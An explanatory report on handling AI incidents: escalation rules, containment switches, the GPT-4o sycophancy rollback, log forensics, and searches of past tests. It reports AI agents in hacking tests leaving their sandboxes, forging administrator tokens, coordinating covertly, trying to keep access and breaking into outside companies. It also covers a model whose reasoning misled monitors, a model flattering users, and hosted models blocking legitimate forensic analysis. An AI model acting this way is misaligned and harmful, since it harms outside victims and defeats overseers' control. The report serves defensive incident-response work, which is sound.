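OpenAI already had a plan for AI safety incidents, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on detecting and triaging critical ones. Such procedures help only when somebody recognises that an incident has begun, and OpenAI found that agents' behaviour did not always fit its existing safety or security categories. On 26 August 2026 it described several additions, some in use and others still in development.

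It is drawing up severity triggers, which are lists of behaviour that staff must escalate, with a set response for each severity level. The examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another company's security controls. These are well chosen because they apply whether or not the agent's task was to hack. The message board would have met the coordination trigger in May and again on 27 June.

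IANS proposes alert thresholds for scanning, unauthorised access, credential use, persistence and attempts to bypass controls. Most of these would suit an ordinary company, but scanning is routine in a hacking test, so an alert for it would fire on every run and soon lose its value. IANS also says staff should isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access, advice that applies directly to the restart of 7 July.

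OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must join a response and who decides on pauses, isolation, other containment measures, notification and restoration. It has not published the names or roles. For the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, the people paged may end the experiment themselves, so advice prompted by those alerts should no longer lack a clear recipient.

OpenAI has two 30-minute limits. The first is for notifying staff, and the second is for responders to show that a severe alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, but under the rules OpenAI described, a person has to pause it. OpenAI was working on a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and its long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

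The second limit is a new rule that makes uncertainty a reason to pause a run. In June, the run continued because nobody had established a need to stop it.

This would have made the most difference on 19 July. If both limits had applied and staff had used all the time allowed, the pause would have come by 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the timeline's entry for the stolen secrets. However, OpenAI describes the limits as part of its reasoning monitoring, and the alert that day came from a conventional security tool, so it isn't clear that the limits cover such an alert.

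A deadline would have achieved less on 27 June, because the responders confirmed during their investigation that the activity was real and the on-call staff then judged it acceptable. If "false positive" can mean real activity that looks harmless, staff could make the same choice under the new rule and still easily meet the deadline. The severity triggers have to prevent this by treating unauthorised coordination as serious, whatever the agents' assigned task.

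Neither rule alone would have prevented the 7 July restart, because staff had already recognised an incident and taken the store offline. The decision to restart depended on who approved it and what they knew. Of the measures OpenAI has announced, the right to approve restoration probably matters most here, provided that whoever holds it must first ask other teams what they have seen.

### The cost of false pauses

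A rule that favours pausing will stop some harmless work. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, while a real incident left to run costs $10 million. If pausing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 500 ($20,000 divided by $10 million).

In the earlier invented example of a detector and a follow-up check, about 1 in 1,000 of the detector's alerts was real, so pausing work for every alert would cost twice as much as it saved. Of the alerts that passed the follow-up check, about 1 in 12 was real, and each pause would cost $20,000 and save about $833,000 on average. Pausing was still clearly worthwhile when the two stages shared some mistakes and only 1 in 116 was real. The half hour allowed for investigation is therefore useful if it weeds out the obvious false alarms, and staff don't need to be close to certain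 before they stop the work.

After the July outage, cybersecurity evaluations resumed within about two days, so a stop on 27 June might have delayed work for roughly as long. The broader pauses after the incident were far more disruptive. OpenAI reports substantial engineering effort, "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and a hold on its largest planned training run. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because these pauses followed a real incident and included extensive repairs, they are a poor guide to how much a brief false alarm would disrupt work. OpenAI has not published how often its new rules have paused work or how many of those pauses proved unnecessary.

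A researcher who loses half a day's work to false pauses every week will press for alerts to be closed, and a tired responder with five minutes left can end the argument by declaring the alert false. Companies can limit this by saving the state of long runs so they can resume where they stopped, and by having another team review a sample of the alerts that responders dismissed. The review should include alerts where the activity was real but someone judged it acceptable, because the alert of 27 June was one of those.

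The balance is different for a public product, because pausing a customer's agent may leave a payment half made or a hospital without a service it relies on, while pausing an internal test delays the developer's own research. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. For customers, that could mean pausing a single session on weak evidence but requiring much stronger evidence to stop the whole service.

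## What to watch and what to switch off during an incident

Once someone with authority has decided to act, responders have to stop the harmful activity with as little disruption as possible, then check that it stays stopped. The situation keeps changing while they work. Agents may find a way around a blocked route, and a fault may spread when an unrelated change moves traffic between servers, so a list of affected machines made in the first hour may be wrong by the third.

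### The questions to keep asking

Responders can ask the same seven questions at fixed intervals, perhaps every 15 minutes in a fast-moving incident, and again after each change they make. They can find most of the answers in existing systems, but any source can be misleading.

| Question | Existing data source | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What is still running? | Job scheduler, cloud console, host sensors | A scheduler lists only the jobs started through it |
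| On which model version? | Model request logs, deployment records | One product name may cover several versions |
| With which credentials? | Identity system, cloud audit logs, access log of the secrets store | Many programs may share one credential |
| Who is affected? | Gateway logs, records of file ownership, support tickets | Some victims may never have used the product |
| Is the harm growing? | Complaint rates, classifier scores, outbound data volumes | Complaints arrive hours or days late |
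| Is containment holding? | Refused connections, failed logins, deliberate test requests | Silence may mean success or a broken sensor |
| Are the logs complete? | Request counts from two separate systems | Both counts may depend on the same logging service |

A live list of running software can omit software that stopped a few minutes ago. On 19 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests created pods, which are small units of software that a cluster of servers starts and stops. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agent-created pods were deleted at 17:11 UTC, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. The timeline doesn't identify who deleted them. Anyone who checked only the live list at 17:37 would have missed those pods, but an audit log of every creation and deletion would include them.

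To judge whether harm is growing, responders need a rate as well as a total. The total number of known victims usually keeps rising after a successful fix, because staff are still finding old cases. The number of new bad requests in the last 15 minutes is a better sign of whether the fix worked.

After a network block, a quiet firewall log could mean that the agents have stopped trying to connect, that they have found a route the firewall doesn't cover, or that the firewall has stopped sending logs. A responder can test the last explanation by attempting a harmless but forbidden connection and checking that the refusal appears in the log. To find an uncovered route, the responder needs a different source, such as the cloud provider's record of traffic leaving the network.

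Comparing counts from two sources can reveal missing logs. If the gateway counted 2 million requests in an hour but the model request log contains only 1.94 million, the team can't yet say what happened in the other 60,000. After agents read the credentials for OpenAI's security sensors on 19 July, responders also had reason to check quiet machines against a second source.

### Estimating how many requests went wrong

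Early in an incident, the team needs a rough figure for its scale. For a fault in a busy service, it can multiply three numbers:

exposed requests = requests per hour × share affected × hours

If a service handles 2 million requests an hour and a fault affects 0.8 per cent of them for 5 hours, the exposure is 2,000,000 × 0.008 × 5 = 80,000 requests. The request rate, the share affected and the duration each have their own uncertainty, and each affects a different decision.

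| Term | Plausible range in this example | Exposure if only this term changes | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million requests an hour | 1.9 to 2.1 million | 76,000 to 84,000 | Almost none |
| 0.8 per cent affected | 0.2 to 3 per cent | 20,000 to 300,000 | How drastic a restriction to impose now |
| 5 hours | 3 to 12 hours | 48,000 to 192,000 | How far back to search, and whom to contact |

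The exposure is 11,400 requests if all three are at the low end and 756,000 if all three are at the high end. A team that reports "80,000" without a range gives its managers far more confidence than the evidence supports.

The gateway counts requests well enough, so the team should spend its time estimating what share of them are bad. Suppose there were 10 million requests, and engineers check 1,000 at random and find eight bad ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent, or 40,000 to 160,000 requests. Checking 10,000 and finding 80 would narrow this to roughly 64,000 to 100,000, but at a minute each the checks would take 167 hours of staff time. If the fault occurs only on certain servers, the team can get the share from the routing log in minutes.

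The share also determines how much harm waiting could do. Suppose engineers can either restore the previous version immediately, which inconveniences every customer, or spend another hour looking for a narrower fix. That hour exposes another 4,000 requests if the share is 0.2 per cent, and 60,000 if it is 3 per cent. Waiting might be reasonable at the lower share but hard to defend at the higher one, so a team that can't tell which it faces should lean towards the quicker fix, provided the fix can be reversed.

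An average can be misleading when the share of affected requests changes. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, the share of misdirected requests rose from 0.8 per cent to 16 per cent in the worst hour. If the same jump happened in the fifth hour of this example, the fault would affect 64,000 requests in the first four hours and 320,000 in the fifth, or 384,000 in all.

The share can also differ between sales channels. Anthropic sells its model directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Applying the initial 0.8 per cent to every channel would have overstated the problem more than fourfold for Amazon's customers and at least 2,000-fold for Google's.

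Responders need account identifiers to tell how many customers were affected, because the 80,000 requests could come from 80,000 customers with one bad answer each or 4,000 customers with 20 each. If even one affected request could cause severe harm, such as by releasing a working weapon design, responders should restrict the model without waiting for these calculations.

### The five deployment corrections

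O'Brien and colleagues describe five types of restriction that a developer can place on a released model, alone or in combination. The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that prepared the restriction beforehand.

| Correction | Examples | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | Seconds to minutes | One account, or everyone not on a list | Cuts off innocent people who share an account |
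| Limits on access frequency | Cap prompts or calls to outside software | Minutes | One user or all users | Long tasks stall, and harm continues more slowly |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, stop customers retraining it | Minutes for a filter, weeks for retraining | Everyone who uses the feature | Blocks legitimate work |
| Limits on use cases | Ban high-stakes applications, disconnect tools | Minutes for tools, days for a ban | Selected applications | Needs knowledge of what each customer does |
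| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its servers, destroy it | Minutes to hours for withdrawal | Everyone | Breaks customers' applications, possibly endangering lives |

Blocking users works best when the developer knows who they are, which is easier with paying customers than with the users of another firm's application. An allowlist, which admits only approved customers, is useful when the attackers are unknown. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company rejects an allowlist because the attackers are skilled enough to break into approved accounts, and withdraws the model from everyone instead.

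Frequency limits are useful against harms that depend on volume. In another hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and customers find they can run agents for long periods. Some people use them to destabilise a small country's government, and others to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores a limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers and keeps it for several months while it identifies the culprits. Such a limit would do little against someone who needs only one answer, such as the design of a pathogen.

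Capability limits range from output filters to changes in the model itself. A filter blocks certain outputs without changing the model, so engineers can add one quickly. Removing a dangerous ability means altering the model and testing it again. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback, a common way to make models refuse, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them. A determined user may still be able to elicit those outputs.

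A shutdown may have to include earlier versions of the model if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Destroying the model is harder to reverse than powering off the servers, and it would prevent investigators from running the model again to study its behaviour. Many service contracts promise a minimum uptime, which can create pressure to restart too soon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want exceptions for severe incidents written into contracts in advance.

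One proposal is to set a low threshold for mild restrictions and a high one for severe restrictions. This makes sense if the mild restriction slows the harm. Filtering outputs, however quickly, does not slow an agent that is copying files out through a network connection.

### Engineering switches

Software teams have other switches, built for faulty releases and stolen passwords. These act on the systems around the model and on customers' access to it, which makes them particularly useful for agents.

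| Switch | What it changes | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | The standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation | Minutes to hours | Every session that uses those instructions | May only partly work, and may change other behaviour |
| Feature flag | A setting that turns one function on or off without a new release | Seconds to minutes | Chosen users, or everyone | Other functions may depend on the one switched off |
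| Rollback | The version of the model or software in use | Minutes to a day or more | Everyone on the faulty version | Loses improvements and brings back old faults |
| Key revocation | Whether a credential still works | Seconds, or until issued tokens expire | Every program that uses the credential | Stops legitimate programs too |
| Network block | Which machines can communicate | Seconds to minutes | A machine, a network or a destination | May cut off updates, customers and the logs themselves |

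Editing a system prompt can have a large effect. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than 99 per cent. Since OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, the result doesn't show how much the prompt alone would achieve. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a test with tens of thousands of agents would still produce some attempts.

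Revoking access may fail if responders delete accounts but leave a compromised signing key in use. A server uses this key to mark access tokens as genuine, so anyone with a copy can make new ones. On 19 July, agents running on a second internal OpenAI model found signing-key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store's cache. They decrypted the key and made themselves a new administrator token, which the store accepted. Deleting every suspicious account would not have stopped them, because they could keep making tokens until OpenAI replaced the key or closed the store.

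A rollback requires keeping the older version ready to run, and it can also bring back an old workaround. One change that Anthropic reversed in September 2025 had removed a temporary fix from December 2024 that was hiding a deeper bug. The rollback made sense as a quick measure, but engineers still had to fix the underlying bug. Anthropic also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there. This precaution is reasonable when the older version works and is easy to restore.

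Corrections may also reach customers on different dates. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September 2025 but finished the rollout on its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had deployed mitigations for every fault and saw no ongoing issues. That may have accurately described what its monitoring showed at the time, but some traffic had not yet received the routing fix. Responders should record the deployment of a fix and the point at which it takes effect everywhere as separate events.

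### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these switches on ChatGPT, which had an enormous number of users. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including for mental health.

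OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good before the release, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one on a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

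The favourable user ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for people. Responders can face the same problem after a release if the product team relies on ratings to decide whether an update is harmful, because flattery will look like an improvement.

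The withdrawal took place in steps over several days.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
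| Tuesday 29 April | Finished for free users, with paying users to follow |

The system prompt edit was a sensible stopgap. OpenAI could make it before replacing the model, and says it reduced much of the harm, but gives no measurements. The full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight. Paying users had to wait longer, and in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that their rollback would finish "hopefully later today".

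OpenAI doesn't say which signals convinced it on Sunday that the update was a problem. It detected the problem much faster than Anthropic detected its routing fault four months later, probably in part because the update changed ordinary conversations for so many people at once.

For GPT-4o, the weak point in the exposure estimate is instead the number of conversations that did harm, which nobody outside OpenAI can say. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the update was fully released by Friday, so the share of conversations with the new model was high. OpenAI could count those conversations from usage logs, but the logs would not show how many people quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because a chatbot had praised the idea.

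Restoring the old version also had a drawback, because it removed all of the update's changes together. The update had combined work on user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent information. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial alone and that the combination may have caused the problem. If engineers could have switched the changes off one at a time, they might have kept some of them. But changes made through training end up in the same model weights, so a feature flag often can't switch off one without the others.

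### OpenAI's containment after 19 July 2026

In the July incident, the activity to stop was in OpenAI's own research systems, so responders could shut it down without taking a service away from customers. At 17:37 UTC on 19 July, they began stopping the active runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test. During the first hours of 20 July they also:

- terminated six pods that the models had created
- disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used to exchange messages
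- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created
- closed known routes to running code on the store and to taking over the server cluster

These numbers show how much responders had to clear away besides the test itself. Stopping an agent doesn't delete the accounts it has made or the instructions it has left for others. One administrator account, created at 16:48 on 19 July, remained until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI reports no sign that anyone used it in that time.

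Later on 20 July, OpenAI changed the test so that it would not start, which worked much like a feature flag. OpenAI initially denied the research workloads all outbound network access and required them to run in stronger isolation. It first blocked their access to the package store, then removed the store from their environment. This was drastic because researchers needed the store to install software, but agents had repeatedly used it to reach the internet.

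Agents had also created public load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, and these may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Blocking only outgoing connections would have left any such exposure in place. OpenAI added controls to prevent anyone from creating more public load balancers and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) conceded that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

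Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models behind most of the attack had been shut down and the weights locked away. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at issue and models derived from it. The technical report doesn't explain what this added to the earlier shutdown, though the later one may have covered more models.

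On 28 July, OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day, it found another checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. OpenAI says this one received little traffic and doesn't report any harm from it. The public statement may have been accurate about the model it described, but the internal report of 23 July covered the whole family and was wrong.

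### Why inventories fail

A model inventory lists every copy of each model, where it is running and who can use it. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended keeping such records for deployed models, including which organisations have access, how they get it and whether anyone else holds the full model. The July case shows that a developer needs the same inventory for research models that never reach a customer.

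A low-traffic checkpoint is easy to miss. It appears near the bottom of a dashboard sorted by activity, and the researcher who started it may have left it running for an occasional experiment. Asking every team to report when it has finished works only if each team remembers what it has running. These are only possible explanations, because OpenAI doesn't say how it compiled its list or found the extra checkpoint.

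Responders can build a more reliable inventory by comparing systems that record different things. Storage logs show where copies of the weights are, the scheduler shows which jobs are using them, and request logs show which versions have served requests recently. Bills for specialised chips can reveal a machine that appears in none of these records. If storage holds 40 copies and teams have reported on only 39, someone has to find the last one before the company announces that it has shut down the model family. Comparing records won't reveal a copy that all of them omit, such as one on somebody's private machine, but it would catch many ordinary oversights.

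The list should also include what the models left behind, such as tokens, stored messages and outside accounts. OpenAI's second internal model used keys it found from the earlier activity to regain administrator control of the store, so shutting down only the original model would have left the danger in place. Agents had also obtained access tokens on 9 July that would stay valid for a year. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four outside accounts that agents had accessed during the Hugging Face incident. The agents had used one to relay traffic and hold files, and another to store data.

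### When to contain at once and when to watch first

Security teams sometimes delay acting against an intruder. O'Brien and colleagues explain that a company may want to learn who the attackers are, what they want, and how to keep them from getting back in before the attackers realise they have been noticed. If responders block the one account they know about, the attacker may switch to an account the responders haven't found.

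This reasoning is much weaker for a developer's own agents. The developer already knows who is running them and can read their transcripts after stopping them. It may also be able to save a run and study a copy in a sealed environment. Watching the agents live adds little and gives them more time to obtain another credential. Immediate containment is the better default, with staff preserving the records as they act.

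Watching is easier to justify when a customer is suspected of misuse, because the developer may not know who is behind the account or whether it is linked to others. While investigators look for linked accounts, the developer can reduce the risk by limiting the account's tools or filtering its most dangerous requests. Watching without limits makes sense only if the likely harm is small or slow, the logs are reliable, and someone can cut access immediately. Otherwise, the team should contain the account first.

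Partial containment can also provide evidence, but it leaves some users at risk. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a model hijacking other customers' requests, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. About 15 per cent of those users' requests continue to get unrelated answers. The security team notices that these answers all concern biology and confirms with customers that they never sent such requests. By five in the morning, it has enough evidence to order a full shutdown. But the customers still exposed were the ones for whom a wrong answer might matter most. It would be safer to move them to their fallbacks and gather the same evidence by sending test requests to the faulty model, as long as the model treated them like real ones.

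Observing a quality fault for a short time is sometimes justified when its cause is unclear. Early complaints about a new model may reflect dislike of any change, and rolling back every release at the first complaint would make improvement impossible. OpenAI's two days of monitoring GPT-4o are defensible for this reason, although some of its own testers had already had doubts. An easily reversible system prompt edit on Saturday might have reduced the harm while staff continued to investigate.

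In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) offers another way to choose, though his framework is for catastrophes far larger than any of these cases. For accidental loss of control, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that deliberately resists control, he recommends a planned escalation, because the system will adapt to each measure. OpenAI's July agents don't clearly fit either category, because OpenAI believes they were fixated on passing a test, yet they adapted to blocked routes much as a system resisting control would. Responders would therefore do better to plan for what a system can do when blocked than to wait to understand its motives.

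An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its motive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, showing that a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. Reassuring reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but it is a poor reason to leave an agent connected to a system it shouldn't be able to reach. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows the same logic.

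Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started, as happened on a small scale when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. After the larger incident, OpenAI decided separately whether to restart each workload, restricted its network access and prompts, and reviewed its use. It kept ExploitGym off and didn't automatically let even lower-risk hacking tests resume. Restarting workloads separately is slower than restarting them all at once, but it leaves responders fewer recent changes to check if something goes wrong again.

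## How responders reconstruct what happened from logs

After stopping an incident, responders still have to work out from the records how it began and how far it spread. They usually do this by building a timeline of what happened, which model or person did it, what harm it caused and what remains unknown. This takes much longer than containment. For example, OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests on 19 July 2026 and published its timeline on 26 August.

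### Copying the records and aligning the clocks

Investigators copy the records first and work only on the copies, so that a mistaken edit can't damage the originals. They compute a hash of each file as they copy it. If the file produces the same hash later, they can show that nobody has changed it. They should also save the agent's files, its permissions at the time and the exact version of the model, in case they want to run the model again. OpenAI moved the checkpoints of its research model into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

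Responders next convert every timestamp to UTC and correct for clocks that ran fast or slow. They can find the difference between two systems' clocks from an event that both recorded. If the sending server logged an almost instant file transfer at 10:00:00 and the receiving server logged it at 10:00:04, responders can subtract four seconds from the receiving server's entries.

Larger disagreements between timelines need another explanation. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online, and used it as an outside base. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running a command there with full administrator rights at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report puts the first code execution in the program at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator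 access at 11:34.

The most likely reason the two companies' times differ is that each listed the earliest event it could confirm from its own records. Clocks rarely drift by hours, and a time-zone mistake would shift all of one company's entries by the same amount, which investigators could check against later events. OpenAI's timeline also shows agents sharing instructions for entering the program at 03:32, which fits Hugging Face's earlier time better. The first event in a timeline may be only the earliest one that left a record someone recognised.

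### Grouping actions and identifying who took them

One attempt to open a file may leave a dozen log entries, so investigators group related entries before interpreting them. Hugging Face grouped the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary of its technical timeline reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). At a minute each, a person would need about 293 hours to read the actions and 105 hours to read the clusters.

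noze gives the number of actions per day.

| Date in July 2026 | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 | 1,135 | Exploring |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

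A low count in the table doesn't mean a day was unimportant. The agents did little on 10 July, but that day they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with one another. The table also covers more than the break-in. According to Dubach, Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted, because the four and a half days include time the agents spent on outside systems. In OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, less than two and a half days before the last recovered action.

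Investigators then have to attribute each group of actions to a model or a person. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. Its logs could show accounts, addresses and commands, but some of the accounts belonged to uninvolved users whose credentials had leaked. OpenAI could identify the models because it had records of its own test runs. It attributed most of the intrusion to the internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with reduced safeguards.

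Even the count of attackers depended on whose records investigators used. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", as though there were only one, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 from OpenAI's records.

Prompts are usually the best evidence that an agent was following a person's orders. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes how researchers found two companies' coding agents installed on a compromised machine and recovered the session logs, including the prompts and the agents' tool use. Such logs can show that someone ordered an attack, which the agents' commands alone may not show. To identify that person, investigators still need other evidence, such as login or payment records.

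### Separating effects from failed attempts

A log of an agent's commands shows what it tried to do, but investigators usually need a record from the targeted system to find out whether a command worked. While cutting off the intruders, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside base, then matched the commands with entries from the company's own servers.

OpenAI's report shows how different the outcomes could be.

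| What the agents tried | What the records showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a trusted software image in OpenAI's package store | The store saved the substitute, and OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it | Tampering, with no known further effect |
| Changing private Hugging Face source code | An automated check ran the agents' code, but the change never reached a release | Partial success |
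| Attaching a copy of an OpenAI server's disk on 19 July | One attempt failed and another succeeded shortly afterwards | Success |
| Copying private Hugging Face code | Agents downloaded four repositories | Confirmed loss |

The strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on how completely the log recorded the relevant events. The lack of a download entry is strong evidence that nothing used the substitute image if the package store recorded every download, but much weaker evidence if it recorded only some.

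Brief summaries can blur these differences. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, cites Hugging Face as saying that the attackers took no user data. Hugging Face's own, more precise summary lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently related to the hacking tests, and some operational records of search queries. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private dataset from a user's account into OpenAI's research environment. Responders could use Hugging Face's logs to establish that someone had read the data and OpenAI's to trace where it ended up.

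Careful responders also mark where the timeline is uncertain or incomplete. For example, they might label each event as confirmed by two systems, recorded by one, or inferred, and add a line such as "no network records from 02:00 to 03:15" so that nobody mistakes missing records for inactivity. Hugging Face says its total covers only the actions it could recover, and nobody has published an estimate of how many it couldn't.

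### How Hugging Face analysed the log with language models

Hugging Face ran agents based on language models over the whole action log. These agents put the events in order, listed technical traces that could help detect the same intruders elsewhere, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Language models also helped its staff decipher most, but not all, of the commands that the intruding agents had encrypted.

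Neither Hugging Face's first announcement nor the summary of its technical timeline explains how staff checked what the models produced. Matching the commands with server logs was a partial check, because a model could not invent an entry on a separate server. OpenAI's investigation later confirmed some events independently. But a reader can't tell how many of the 6,280 clusters a person examined, or how often the models grouped unrelated actions or mistook an attempt for a success. Responders can reduce such errors by making the model cite the original log entry for every event, then having a person check all the serious events and a random sample of the rest.

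The evidence was unusually hard to interpret because, as Lee points out, it was full of the agents' own commentary and of test code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face's staff could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. This was sensible, because responders who can safely replace a whole server don't need to know whether every suspicious file on it is dangerous, as long as they save a copy of the server first.

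### Why commercial models refused the evidence

Hugging Face began the analysis with leading models hosted by other companies, which it doesn't name. It had to send them large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also meant that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

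One reply is that Hugging Face could have arranged access beforehand through a trusted-access programme, which gives approved security teams models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 without its usual safety classifiers through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. But companies can join only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Hugging Face doesn't say whether it had sought an exemption from any provider.

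The reply is a fair criticism of Hugging Face's preparation, since a company that hosts so much AI software could expect to need help analysing an attack. It also suggests that the filters needn't change for everyone, and Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But even with prior approval, Hugging Face would still have been sending live credentials to another company. That provider might even have been the company whose agents were behind the attack, since nobody at Hugging Face knew at the time whose agents they were.

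Lee argues that the fallback should be a tested model, not a process for requesting special permission. He co-wrote a paper on the incident that reaches the same conclusion, so his post isn't independent support for it. His advice is still sound for a company with enough computing power. A smaller company may have to depend on prior approval or an outside forensic firm, and should test that arrangement with realistic attack data before an emergency.

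### Anthropic's search of past tests

Unlike Hugging Face, which knew it had been attacked, Anthropic had to search for incidents that nobody had reported. After OpenAI announced its breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests to see whether its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which that might have happened.

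Anthropic's staff began the search on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest in April. In each, a set-up mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the model that it had no access. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

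Anthropic's July search for relevant transcripts missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search because there were many transcripts and the company wanted to publish quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic reports in its later assessment that this set contained a fourth incident, from January.

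| Model | Affected runs | What happened | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | July search |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | July search |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | July search |
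| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Later search |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

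Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was thorough. A method that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about these four when it ran the search, which made them an easier test than unknown incidents. Models that review transcripts can also be misled by another model's false explanation. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the incidents, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because its written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

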